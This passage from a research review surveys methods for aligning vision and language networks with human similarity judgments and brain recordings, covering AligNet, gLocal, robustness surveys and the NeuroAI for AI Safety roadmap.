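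p(a, b) = e^S_ab / (e^S_ab + e^S_ac + e^S_bc)

where c is the third image. The loss is −ln p for the pair that the person left together.

Take a lizard, a fern and a horse, and a network that is misled by colour and texture. The person picks the fern as the odd one out, so the right pair is lizard and horse. (The similarities are invented.)

| Pair | S | Probability | Slope of the loss | S after a step of size 1 | New probability |
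|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| Lizard and horse | 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.76 | 1.76 | 0.55 |
| Fern and horse | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The loss starts at 1.41 and falls to 0.60. The slope for each pair is its predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the chosen pair and 0 for the others. (In practice training changes the network's weights, and the similarities follow.)

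A target of 1 trains the network to be certain, but people often disagree. If 60 percent of people would pick the fern as the odd one out, 30 percent the horse and 10 percent the lizard, better targets are 0.6 for lizard and horse, 0.3 for lizard and fern, and 0.1 for fern and horse. Training then stops adjusting the network's probabilities once they match how often people make each choice.

### Reweighting the features a network already has

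*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that scaling up networks trained on ImageNet did not consistently bring them closer to human similarity judgments.

The simplest remedy leaves the network alone and changes how much each of its features counts. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people, who scored pairs of pictures from 0 to 10 for similarity. There were six sets of 120 pictures: animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. They modelled the similarity of images i and j as

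s_ij = Σ w_k f_ik f_jk

where f_ik is the activity of unit k for image i, and fitted one weight w_k per unit. This is the same operation that repaired the two-unit layer in the example of the mouse, cow, cup and car. The weights explained nearly twice as much of the variance in ratings for held-out pairs as the raw features did. When Peterson and colleagues shuffled the features, the model explained at most 1 percent, so the fit was not just a product of having thousands of adjustable weights.

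But weights fitted to fruits did not work for animals. The method had learned what matters when people compare fruits, not a general human sense of similarity. In 2020, Attarian, Roads and Mozer worked on the same problem, also transforming a network's features to predict similarity judgments.

### Why a naive fit damages the features

THINGS covers far more kinds of objects, so a transformation fitted to it should be more general. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues replaced each list of unit activities x with Wx + b, where W is a full matrix that can mix units as well as rescale them. Their first version minimized the odd-one-out loss plus λ‖W‖², the usual penalty on large weights. It matched human choices well but made the features worse for other tasks.

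For example, suppose one unit distinguishes animals from objects and another distinguishes tabby cats from Siamese cats. THINGS has only one photograph of a cat, so no triplet contains two cats and no human choice depends on the second unit. A nonzero weight on that unit increases the penalty without improving predictions of human choices, so the fit shrinks the weight to zero. The transformed features then no longer distinguish the two breeds.

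The remedy is to change what the penalty pulls towards. Penalizing ‖W − mI‖², where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged and m is a scale, keeps a feature as it was unless the judgments give a reason to change it. The final version, the gLocal transform, adds a term for local structure:

loss = (1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²

L_global is the odd-one-out loss. L_local uses ImageNet photographs without human judgments. It turns each photograph's similarities to the others into probabilities, before and after the transformation, and grows as the two sets diverge. Close neighbours get most of the probability, so the term mainly preserves each photograph's similarities to them.

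The researchers tested this on a version of CLIP by checking whether each of 50,000 photographs kept its nearest neighbour. With the naive fit, only 12.2 percent did. Pulling W towards mI raised the figure to 73.7 percent, and adding L_local raised it only slightly further, to 76.3 percent. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that gLocal considerably improved learning from few examples and the detection of unusual images, while the naive fit harmed both. However, gLocal matched human judgments marginally less well than the naive fit did.

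### Ten million synthetic judgments

A linear map can only rearrange what a network's last layer already contains. To change the networks themselves, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025, built a much larger set of artificial judgments called AligNet. The procedure has three stages:

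1. Fit a teacher to people. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which learned, like CLIP, from images paired with text. The researchers fitted a linear map from its features to THINGS, using estimated probabilities of each choice as targets and a penalty that pulls W towards mI. Its agreement with human choices rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, where guessing gives 33.3 and the noise ceiling is 66.7.
2. Generate judgments. They sorted ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into clusters by the teacher's adjusted features. Each of the 10 million triplets takes two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher supplies a probability for each pair.
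3. Train the students. Each student network learns to give the same probabilities as the teacher. A second penalty grows as the student's weights move away from their starting values, which protects what it learned before.

The students were ViTs that had learned in different ways, including from labels, from captions and from unlabelled images.

Only the first stage uses the human judgments, and it uses them only to adjust a linear map. The later stages copy from one network to another. As with model neurons, a student could therefore improve because of the teacher's own training rather than the human judgments. To test this, the researchers ran the whole procedure with a teacher that had not been fitted to those judgments.

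### A test at three levels

THINGS mostly compares dissimilar objects, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new test set, Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets show three quite different things, some show three pictures from one category, and some show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network scores a point when it picks the same image as the majority.

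| Network and triplets | Original | Unadjusted teacher | Human-fitted teacher | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, different things | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| ViT-B, one category | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B, category boundary | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| DINOv2, different things | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| DINOv2, one category | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 65.9% |
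| DINOv2, category boundary | 89.7% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.2% |

ViT-B learned from ImageNet labels and DINOv2 from unlabelled images. ViT-B began close to chance on the broadest comparisons. Some scores exceed the agreement between people because that agreement is measured by comparing one person with the majority of the other four. A majority averages out personal quirks, so a network trained on average choices can match it better than an individual does.

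Training with the unadjusted teacher produced much of ViT-B's improvement but made DINOv2 worse at all three levels, so DINOv2's gains depend on the human judgments. The networks' uncertainty also became higher on the triplets that people were unsure about. On the broadest comparisons, its correlation with people's response times rose from near zero to between 0.4 and 0.5.

To compare the two versions of ViT-B more directly, researchers picked 200 pairs of photographs, each from a single ImageNet category, for which the versions' similarity estimates differed most. They then asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the version trained by the human-fitted teacher and at −0.12 with the other, and every participant's ratings matched the first version better. Because the pairs were extreme cases, these results show the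 direction of the change but are a poor guide to its size. On older ratings of pictures within categories such as fruits and furniture, the two versions were much closer.

Retraining the network mattered much more for ViT-B than for the smaller SigLIP student. On the broadest comparisons, SigLIP scored 68.2 percent with a linear map fitted to THINGS and 68.5 percent after the full procedure. ViT-B's score rose from 41.0 to 67.7 percent. SigLIP's features seem to have contained the broad distinctions already, while ViT-B had to get them from the teacher.

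### Few examples and shifted categories

The training aimed to improve agreement with people, so the gains on ordinary vision tasks are more surprising, though a smaller share of those gains comes from the human judgments.

In the hardest test, where a linear classifier had to learn each class from a single labelled example, AligNet training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original value. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that most of the improvement also appeared with a teacher that hadn't been fitted to human judgments, so it came mainly from copying a strong network. Using the human-fitted teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 comparisons, but by small margins (p < 0.01).

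AligNet training helped most consistently under distribution shift. In the BREEDS tests, a classifier learns a broad class such as "dog" from some breeds and has to recognize others. Every network, including the teacher, improved on all four versions. The researchers take the teacher's gain as a sign that the human data matters more here, since a network can hardly improve by copying itself.

That inference is reasonable, but BREEDS suits the method unusually well. It consists of ImageNet categories, and AligNet's triplets come from all of ImageNet, so the student has already learned to place the supposedly new breeds near the old ones. A ViT-B trained on AligNet from random starting weights did as well as the pretrained networks on two of the four versions of BREEDS, but much worse on one-shot ImageNet classification (about 27 percent, against 56 for SigLIP). BREEDS seems to measure the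 grouping that AligNet directly teaches. A stricter test would use broad classes that ImageNet does not contain.

The effect on robustness depended on the kind of test. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks get them wrong, rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. These photographs are unaltered, so the result doesn't measure robustness to adversarial attacks of the kind used in the V1 and IT experiments. On noise, blur and similar corruptions, the average gain was 1.8 points, and the SigLIP networks got slightly worse. Networks that already have good features evidently gain less. For SigLIP2, a stronger successor to SigLIP, AligNet training made little difference on such tests or did harm, although it still helped in most one-shot tests.

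### More judgments were not the missing ingredient

Fine-tuning the students directly on the 4.7 million real judgments in THINGS, instead of AligNet's artificial ones, lowered their one-shot accuracy on ImageNet below that of the network before fine-tuning in almost all settings. These students matched even THINGS less well than those trained on AligNet, which suggests that they had overfitted.

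One plausible explanation is that THINGS has only 1,854 photographs, few enough for a network with tens of millions of weights to memorize. The number of judgments is not the explanation, because AligNet kept most of its one-shot benefit with a hundredth of the triplets. The choice of triplets also matters. Students did consistently and substantially worse when the researchers drew AligNet's triplets at random, as THINGS does. Three random pictures usually have little to do with each other, so choosing among them provides little information. Drawing two of the three pictures from the same ImageNet class worked as well as using clusters, so the images need to be grouped in some way, but the grouping doesn't have to be based on human judgments.

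### Judging what people do to each other

Photographs of single objects leave out most of what people notice about other people. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) used 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They collected 49,484 judgments from 245 participants, who were asked to "focus on what the people are doing" and pick the odd one out. They then fine-tuned several video and image networks with low-rank adaptation, which changed less than 2 percent of the weights. One part of the loss penalizes a network unless it places a clip closer to its match than to the odd one out by at least a set margin. The other part, applied six times per pass through the data, rewards correlation between the network's distances and the human ones across a batch of 24 clips.

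They tested the networks on 50 clips not used in training, scoring each network by the squared rank correlation between its distances between clips and those from people's judgments. The noise ceiling was 0.213. Training on human judgments raised the score of V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta, from 0.086 to 0.172. Before this training, no vision network matched the best text model, MPNet, which scored 0.134 using one-sentence captions of the clips, even though the participants had seen no captions.

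To test whether the judgments had only taught the networks what a caption would contain, Garcia and Isik trained V-JEPA 2.1, a later version, on MPNet's similarities instead of people's. It scored 0.123, compared with 0.165 when trained on human judgments. Even a perfect copy of MPNet would score only 0.134, so the human judgments must have supplied information that the captions left out. The caption-trained network was also worse at predicting four of five social qualities, including how positive an interaction looks and who dominates it. It was not worse at predicting whether the people are communicating, which captions often mention explicitly.

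The most ambitious test used animations in which two geometric shapes interact, with no faces or bodies. The researchers froze V-JEPA 2.1 and trained a classifier on 400 animations. The classifier got 81 percent of 100 new animations right, up from 55 percent before the network learned from the human judgments. Agreement among people was about 83 percent. With only 100 test animations, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 72 to 87 percent, but the gain is too large to be noise. Accuracy on a standard action recognition test rose by two points for V-JEPA 2.1 and did not change for another network, so the social training had not made them worse at recognizing actions. All the participants came through one American university's research platform, and people elsewhere may group the same scenes differently.

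### Similarity that changes with context

All these methods give each picture one fixed place. People's judgments move. Asked about a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a person might group the cart with the canoe as vehicles, or with the dog because both pictures contain animals. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let a fourth picture decide. They compute the similarity of images i and j in context c as

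s_ij = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where a small trained network produces the matrix A_c from the context picture. With features for "animal" and "vehicle", the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (0.7, 0.7). Without context the cart is equally similar to both (0.7). If a picture of a deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the cart's similarity to the dog becomes 1.4 and to the canoe 0.35, and the canoe is the odd one out.

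The AligNet version of DINOv2 reached 59.8 percent agreement with people using a fixed transformation fitted to the same data, and 68.7 percent using the context-dependent transformation. Across six networks, context added 8 to 9 percentage points. The abstract's "up to a 15% improvement" is relative to the accuracy without context.

The data make this gain hard to interpret. In the original task, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets of the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture, with the central picture as context. The "odd one out" is therefore always the rejected picture, which the person found less similar to the context. A model can find it by comparing each picture with the context, without any change in how the three relate to each other.

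Their formula allows this shortcut. If A_c is c cᵀ, then s_ij is (c · x_i)(c · x_j), the product of the two pictures' similarities to the context. If the three pictures' similarities to the context are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the products are 0.56, 0.16 and 0.14, so the third picture is the odd one out. The comparison model was not given the context picture, so it could not use the shortcut. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion may have introduced regularities and that people never said the two chosen pictures resembled each other. A better baseline would pick whichever picture is least similar to the context on a fixed scale. New judgments of the same triplet under different contexts would be better still.

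### Judgments and recordings as training targets

**Cost and information.** Participants in Levels each received £8.47, including a bonus, for 330 choices in about 45 minutes, or 2.6 pence per choice. A choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If people pick the most common answer two thirds of the time and otherwise split evenly between the other two, each choice gives only about 0.33 bits of information about which answer is most common, so each bit costs roughly 8 pence. Peterson and colleagues paid half a cent per rating, or about $2,100 for the whole collection.

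A recording may well carry more bits per trial than a judgment. If signal and noise are both normally distributed, an fMRI voxel with noise variance four times its signal variance, as in the earlier example, gives ½ log₂(1 + ¼), or 0.16 bits, each time a stimulus is shown. But a scan covers thousands of voxels, although neighbouring ones carry much the same information. Judgments are cheap mainly because they need no scanner, surgeon or shielded room. Every bit in a judgment also concerns the property the experimenter asked about, whereas much of what a scan records, such as where an edge falls on the retina, may be useless for the task.

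Similarity judgments and brain recordings are both noisy, and averaging helps with both. Some of the disagreement between people's judgments is real information about ambiguous pictures, which soft targets preserve, while head movement and slow drift in recordings add no useful information. But judgments have their own systematic distortions, because people follow the instructions and may reason in words about what the experimenter wants.

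The THINGS judgments came from thousands of people, while the Natural Scenes Dataset recorded only eight. However, each of those eight saw about five times as many pictures as THINGS contains. The THINGS photographs form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so 4.7 million judgments cover less than half a percent of them. With brain recordings, researchers need only one response to each picture to compute the similarity between every pair.

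People judge similarity at the end of perception, after they have recognized the objects, so their judgments cannot show how V1 responds to an edge or what happens in the first tenth of a second. Recordings can, but they may miss how people finally interpret a picture. Peterson and colleagues cite earlier work in which activity in human IT resembled activity in monkey IT more than it resembled people's similarity judgments. So even a network that matched IT perfectly would not fully match those judgments.

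Brain recordings and similarity judgments have so far helped with different failures. V1 recordings made networks more robust to noise and blur, and IT recordings made them harder to attack. Similarity judgments mainly rearranged the networks' categories, which helps when examples are few or when a familiar class appears in a new form. But if Shao, Ren and colleagues are right about why networks trained on human fMRI resist attacks, a network whose categories were rearranged by similarity judgments should resist them too.

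None of these five teams trained a network on both recordings and judgments, so we can't tell from their results whether one adds anything to the other. A fair test would train four copies of one network on the same photographs, using judgments for one copy, recordings for another, both for a third, and another network's similarities for the fourth. It would then compare how well the copies withstand attacks and image corruptions, how well they learn from one example, and how human-like their errors are. The data exist, since the THINGS judgments belong to a larger collection that also includes brain recordings.

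## Comparisons across existing models and the theory of human-like representations

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained a network on human or brain data and measured the effect. In other studies, researchers score dozens or hundreds of already trained networks on their similarity to people or brains and on their robustness, then check whether the two scores rise together. These surveys need less computation than training experiments and can cover far more kinds of network.

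Comparisons across existing models cannot show that human-like representations cause robustness, because the networks also differ in many other ways. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that networks trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet tended to be both more human-like and better at learning from few examples. The extra images could have caused both. Networks of the same design also tend to score alike, so a survey of hundreds of networks contains far fewer than hundreds of independent cases. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested a correlation of 0.98 by experiment and found that the supposed cause did not produce the effect.

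A survey of existing models can still provide evidence against a claim. For example, if human-like networks are no more robust than others, similarity to humans alone is probably not enough to make a network robust.

### Learning from a teacher with a different representation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also have a theory of why similarity should help. They describe a representation by whether each object i is closer to j or to k, for every pair of other objects j and k. For n objects there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such comparisons, or 12 for the mouse, cow, cup and car. The representational alignment of two systems is the share of these comparisons on which they agree, and ε is the share on which they differ.

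Suppose a teacher, Alice, sees a goat and wants to tell a student, Bob, where it belongs among the objects they both know. She can only answer questions of this form, for instance that the goat is closer to the cow than to the cup. Each answer rules out part of Bob's space. The argument then has four steps:

1. If Bob's representation agrees completely with Alice's, the number of answers he needs grows at least in proportion to d log n, where d is the number of dimensions. This is an earlier result by Jamieson and Nowak.
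2. If they disagree on a share ε of the questions, each answer is wrong for Bob with probability ε. It is as if Alice's messages went through a noisy line that flips each bit with that probability.
3. Information theory gives the useful information that one answer can carry over such a line: C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).
4. Bob therefore needs 1/C times as many answers.

When ε is 0.1, Bob needs 1.9 times as many answers, and when it is 0.3 he needs 8.4 times as many. At 0.5, C is zero and he learns nothing, because Alice's answers have no relation to his space. Above 0.5 he needs fewer answers again, because he can reverse them. If he disagrees with Alice on 90 percent of questions, reversing every answer makes him right 90 percent of the time. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with learning best at very high or very low alignment and worst in the middle. It also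 covers learning from a few labelled examples, because a label such as "animal" combines several of these answers.

A network can only reach the low end of the curve by systematically disagreeing with people. If it merely ignored human categories, it would agree with them about half the time, which is the worst level of agreement.

### The survey of 491 networks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with the similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected. They then took the five networks that matched the ratings best, the five that matched them worst and the five closest to the average, and tested them on unusual pictures of ImageNet objects.

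| Test pictures | Best match | Average match | Worst match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The best-matching networks also learned new classes best from 1 to 80 examples per class, and the worst-matching networks again tended to do better than the average ones.

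These percentages don't account for general ability, and ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on the three tests. After correcting for ImageNet accuracy, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.24 between accuracy on these tests and a network's squared distance from the average match, which expl ​ain at most 6 percent of the remaining variation. For learning from a single example, they put the figure at about 20 percent. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look less like the photographs that people had rated.

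The data are also an imperfect test of the theory. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50 percent agreement, while the statistic puts it at the average of the surveyed networks, which may be different. The low end may also depend on one design. The survey's four BEiT networks, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, all learned well from few examples despite very low alignment, and they could make up most of the bottom five.

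The theory also covers adversarial attacks, but it defines an adversarial example as the object on which teacher and student disagree most. Under that definition, a student that disagrees less on average will almost automatically disagree less in the worst case. We can infer little from this about tiny changes to pixels, and the photographs in the survey were unaltered.

### Brain scores and deliberate attacks

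In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested 118 vision networks against deliberate attacks. They ran AutoAttack at strengths of a quarter, a half and one grey level, and compared the networks' accuracy under attack with their scores on 106 Brain-Score tests.

Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13 percent of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1 percent under the weakest attack and was not significantly related to robustness under stronger ones. Average performance on engineering tests, such as recognizing distorted pictures, explained up to 27 percent.

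Some individual tests predicted robustness better than these averages, including predicting V1 and V2 responses to pictures of textures, and classifying a picture by its shape when its texture suggests a different object. Hoak and colleagues describe all of these as measuring a preference for texture, but the classification tests give higher scores for choosing shape. Their link to robustness therefore fits the shift towards shape in Shao and colleagues' brain-guided networks. However, these tests were picked out from 318 correlations (106 tests at three strengths), some of which would be high by chance.

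Hoak and colleagues left out seven VOneNets because AutoAttack could not run on them, and suggest that earlier tests overestimated how robust these networks are. This strengthens the earlier doubts about VOneNet's random variation. Leaving out the VOneNets also removed the networks with a built-in V1, which were among the most likely to show a link between robustness and similarity to the brain.

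The neurons may partly explain the weak link. In their 2022 study of macaque IT, Guo, Lee and colleagues found that single neurons are sensitive to small image changes. People's recognition seems much harder to disturb, perhaps because it combines the activity of many neurons. A network that copied each neuron faithfully would also copy its sensitivity, and would still need the brain's way of combining neurons.

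### Pictures that divide robust networks

Robust networks do not necessarily categorize things as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained classifiers disagreed. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

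A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other viewers 85 to 87 percent of the time. Each network matched people's answers only 49 to 51 percent of the time, and agreement stayed close to chance even on pictures that all ten viewers put in the same category.

This figure follows partly from the design. When two networks give opposite answers and a person must pick one, exactly one network agrees with the person, so the average across the networks must be 50 percent. No network stood out, which is the informative result. In Reznik and colleagues' simulations, a network whose category boundaries matched people's would have scored 86 to 88 percent.

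Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67 percent of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. They explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images very close to natural photographs, and these pictures can lie well outside that range.

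Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more often. But all 17 came from the top of a robustness ranking, so they may have been too similar to reveal a trend. The study also had no ordinarily trained networks for comparison, so adversarial training may still have increased these networks' agreement with people.

### Scale improves behaviour more than neural prediction

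Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided some of the problems of surveys by training their own networks, more than 600 in all. They varied the design, the size and the amount of training data separately, and used no brain data. With C as the amount of training computation in units of 10¹³ operations, they fitted these curves:

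behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

The behaviour score compares a network's object confusions with those of primates. The neural score measures how well the network predicts recordings from the visual areas between V1 and IT. A score of 1 is the best that the data allow.

The behaviour curve heads towards 1, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The neural curve levels off at 0.48. Training without labels led to a similar plateau, and adversarial fine-tuning moved networks along the existing curve rather than above it. Linsley and colleagues had found that the match to IT declined among the most accurate networks, but they had compared ready-made networks that differed in many ways at once.

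The plateau is one of the better arguments for training on brain recordings. If larger networks and more photographs won't close the gap, researchers need another source of information. Gokce and Schrimpf suggest co-training on brain data as one option.

### Predicting the network from the brain

The neural score is incomplete because it only tests how well a network predicts the brain. Suppose a brain area has 100 neurons with unrelated responses. Network A has 90 units, each a copy of a different neuron. Network B has 10,000 unrelated units, of which 100 copy the neurons and 9,900 do something else. A linear map predicts 90 percent of the brain's activity from A and all of it from B. B scores higher because the map can give its 9,900 surplus units a weight of zero, even though B's later layers may rely on them heavily.

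Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar look for such surplus features by predicting in the opposite direction, from neurons to network units. In the example, A would score 100 percent and B only 1 percent. They applied the test to macaque IT in *Reverse Predictivity* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026). Networks that explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Prediction between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions.

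Model units that the brain shares also seem to matter more for behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) compare the units that activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex predicts best with those it predicts worst. They report that the best-predicted units are better at predicting how well people and macaques tell objects apart.

A flexible map can also hide which parts of a network correspond to which parts of the brain. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* describes an experiment on brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. The researchers tried to predict these regions' responses first without the network units that had similar preferences, then from those units alone. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

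Stricter maps would limit this problem. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* proposes one such kind, between-animal transforms applied in both directions. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that a model should match both behaviour and internal activity as closely as individuals match each other.

Reverse prediction can mislead too, since a network whose only unit copied one neuron would score 100 percent. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks without brain data, using a penalty that concentrated one layer's activity in fewer dimensions. Reverse prediction from 168 IT sites rose from 12 to 29 percent, and the harmonic mean of forward and reverse prediction rose from about 20 to 31 percent. They call the loss in forward prediction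 modest, but these rounded figures imply that it fell from roughly 60 to 33 percent.

### Accuracy, human errors and interpretability

In Gokce and Schrimpf's networks, behaviour became more human-like as accuracy rose. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, found a weaker relation among 45 models, including recent commercial systems. In one task, the models named objects from 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of these matched people's errors as closely as people match one another's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the four. The rank correlation between accuracy and similarity to people's errors was 0.38.

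The two results may be compatible. A network that is less accurate than people becomes more like them as it stops making mistakes that they don't make. Once it is more accurate than people, further gains have to come from images that people get wrong, so its errors match theirs less.

Interpretability is another separate property. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested how well 377 people understood the features of six vision transformers. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. On a scale where chance is 50, a network trained on labels scored 86, and four newer general-purpose networks of the same size scored 71 to 80. Features were easier to interpret when they responded to small areas and when the network's representation followed broad human categories. Agreement with people on fine distinctions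 did not help, nor did better performance on other tasks. But with only six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a link with performance.

Training on similarity judgments mainly rearranges broad categories, so it might also make features easier to interpret. Researchers could test this by running the same clicking task on networks before and after AligNet training.

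### Choosing a training target

A high average brain score is a poor target for improving resistance to attacks, since Hoak and colleagues found that it explained little of the variation in resistance. The choice of recordings and loss probably matters more. Training through a linear readout has the same weakness as the forward score, because it rewards brain-like features without discouraging others.

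A second loss term could penalize units that the recordings cannot predict. But 168 sites are a tiny sample of IT, so a strict penalty would also remove features found in unrecorded parts of IT. A more reasonable penalty would apply only to units that one monkey's recordings predict less well than they predict another monkey's neurons.

Matching human representations is the wrong goal for some tasks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the example of protein folding, where human representations help little and a network should instead reflect the physical laws involved.

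They also suggest that if a network can't reach a high level of alignment, avoiding alignment may give better results, because a partial increase could leave the network at the bottom of the U. Their theory implies this only for networks that start below 50 percent agreement with people. Above that point, every increase should help. Researchers could check this by saving copies of a network at intervals while it trains on similarity judgments, then measuring how well each copy learns from a few examples.

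## Whether brain-like representations would help align AI with human values

Most of the gains so far have been in accuracy, robustness or agreement with human judgments. Some researchers hope that human-like representations would also help with value alignment. Their case has three premises:

1. Training on brain data or human judgments can make a network's representations more human-like.
2. A network with human-like representations applies what it has learned to new situations in the way people expect.
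3. People can more easily instruct, predict and correct a system that does so.

Each premise depends on the one before it. Even if all three hold, people would still have to give such a system the goals they want it to have, though this would be easier.

### The roadmap's case for brain data

The fullest version of this case is in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and 14 co-authors, including Andreas Tolias, who worked on the mouse and monkey V1 experiments. They sort safety problems into three groups, following a 2018 DeepMind framework. Robustness problems concern unexpected inputs. Specification problems arise when a system does what people said instead of what they meant. Assurance problems concern checking that a system works as intended. The roadmap lists fine-tuning on brain data as a way to improve robustness and specification, but not assurance.

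Mineault and colleagues start from the fact that companies train AI systems mainly on what people write, say and choose, which are the end products of thinking. A network can learn to reproduce these by a shortcut, then fail in a situation where the shortcut doesn't work. One remedy is process supervision, which rewards a system for taking the right steps as well as for reaching the right answer, for instance by checking every line of a mathematical solution. Brain recordings could extend this to thinking that nobody writes down. The roadmap suggests four uses:

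- moral judgments, complex emotions and other things that are hard to label;
- skills that people can't explain, such as avoiding a car accident;
- reasoning and planning in many steps;
- hidden states such as intent, malice or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which may not match a person's behaviour.

Before writing, a language model might, for example, generate "brain tokens" that stand in for a person's thoughts, and base its text on them. A Go program might learn to consider each move in its search about as often as a player's brain activity suggests the player does.

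Mineault and colleagues want at least tens of hours of recordings per person, and ideally hundreds, from a small number of people. They suggest recording people while they play games such as Diplomacy, which involve cooperation, ethics and guessing what others think. But they would first want to know where brain data would be more useful than behavioural data, either because behaviour can't reveal the information at all or because brain data provides more information per dollar.

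For the second possibility, they cite an estimate that a wide range of human behaviour conveys at most 10 bits per second. In their survey of systems that decode brain activity, the best rate for decoding speech from implanted electrodes was 13.3 bits per second, and the best for fMRI was 7. What matters for training is how much a recording adds to what the person would have said, but these rates measure how quickly a computer can recover words or pictures that the experimenter could usually have learned by asking.

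However, 10 bits per second may be too high a bar. The odd-one-out choices that Muttenthaler and colleagues collected provided at most 0.2 bits per second, and considered moral judgments probably provide information no faster. Brain data could therefore compete with the labels researchers actually collect, even at rates far below 10 bits per second, if it contains the right information. As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues had not yet seen a clear demonstration of brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

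### Scans of people making moral judgments

The first premise has good support for vision and speech, where training on brain data made networks better at predicting brain activity in people or animals whose recordings they had not been trained on. One objection is that raising a network's similarity score does not necessarily make the rest of the network human-like. Another is that nearly all of this evidence concerns seeing, hearing and reading, while value alignment depends on how a system represents harm, fairness and other people's intentions.

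Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested this more relevant case in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used fMRI recordings of people who read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each on a four-point scale. They tuned BERT and similar language models on these scans, on the everyday-morality questions in a benchmark called ETHICS, or on both. They measured the models' accuracy on ETHICS and their brain score, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity on held-out data.

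| Model | Accuracy, tuned on ETHICS | Accuracy, tuned on ETHICS and scans | Brain score before tuning | Brain score after tuning on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The accuracies are averages over 3 to 28 training runs, and single runs differed from each other far more than these averages do. Karpov and colleagues conclude that the scans improved neither measure. The models also predicted activity in the brain regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in the visual regions used as a control.

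Because the training did not make the models more brain-like, this experiment can't show whether a more brain-like representation of moral situations would improve moral judgment. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* also mentions null results from tuning language models on scans of moral decisions, and suggests that there was too little data. That is plausible, but it will remain a guess until somebody records more. Garcia and Isik had more success on a related subject with cheaper data, using ordinary similarity judgments to bring video networks much closer to how people group social interactions.

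### Learning values from 50 actions

One objection to the second premise is that gains from brain data often don't extend beyond the training material. For instance, Dapello and colleagues' IT-trained network did not improve on new object categories. The best reply to this objection is an experiment that directly tested generalization on values.

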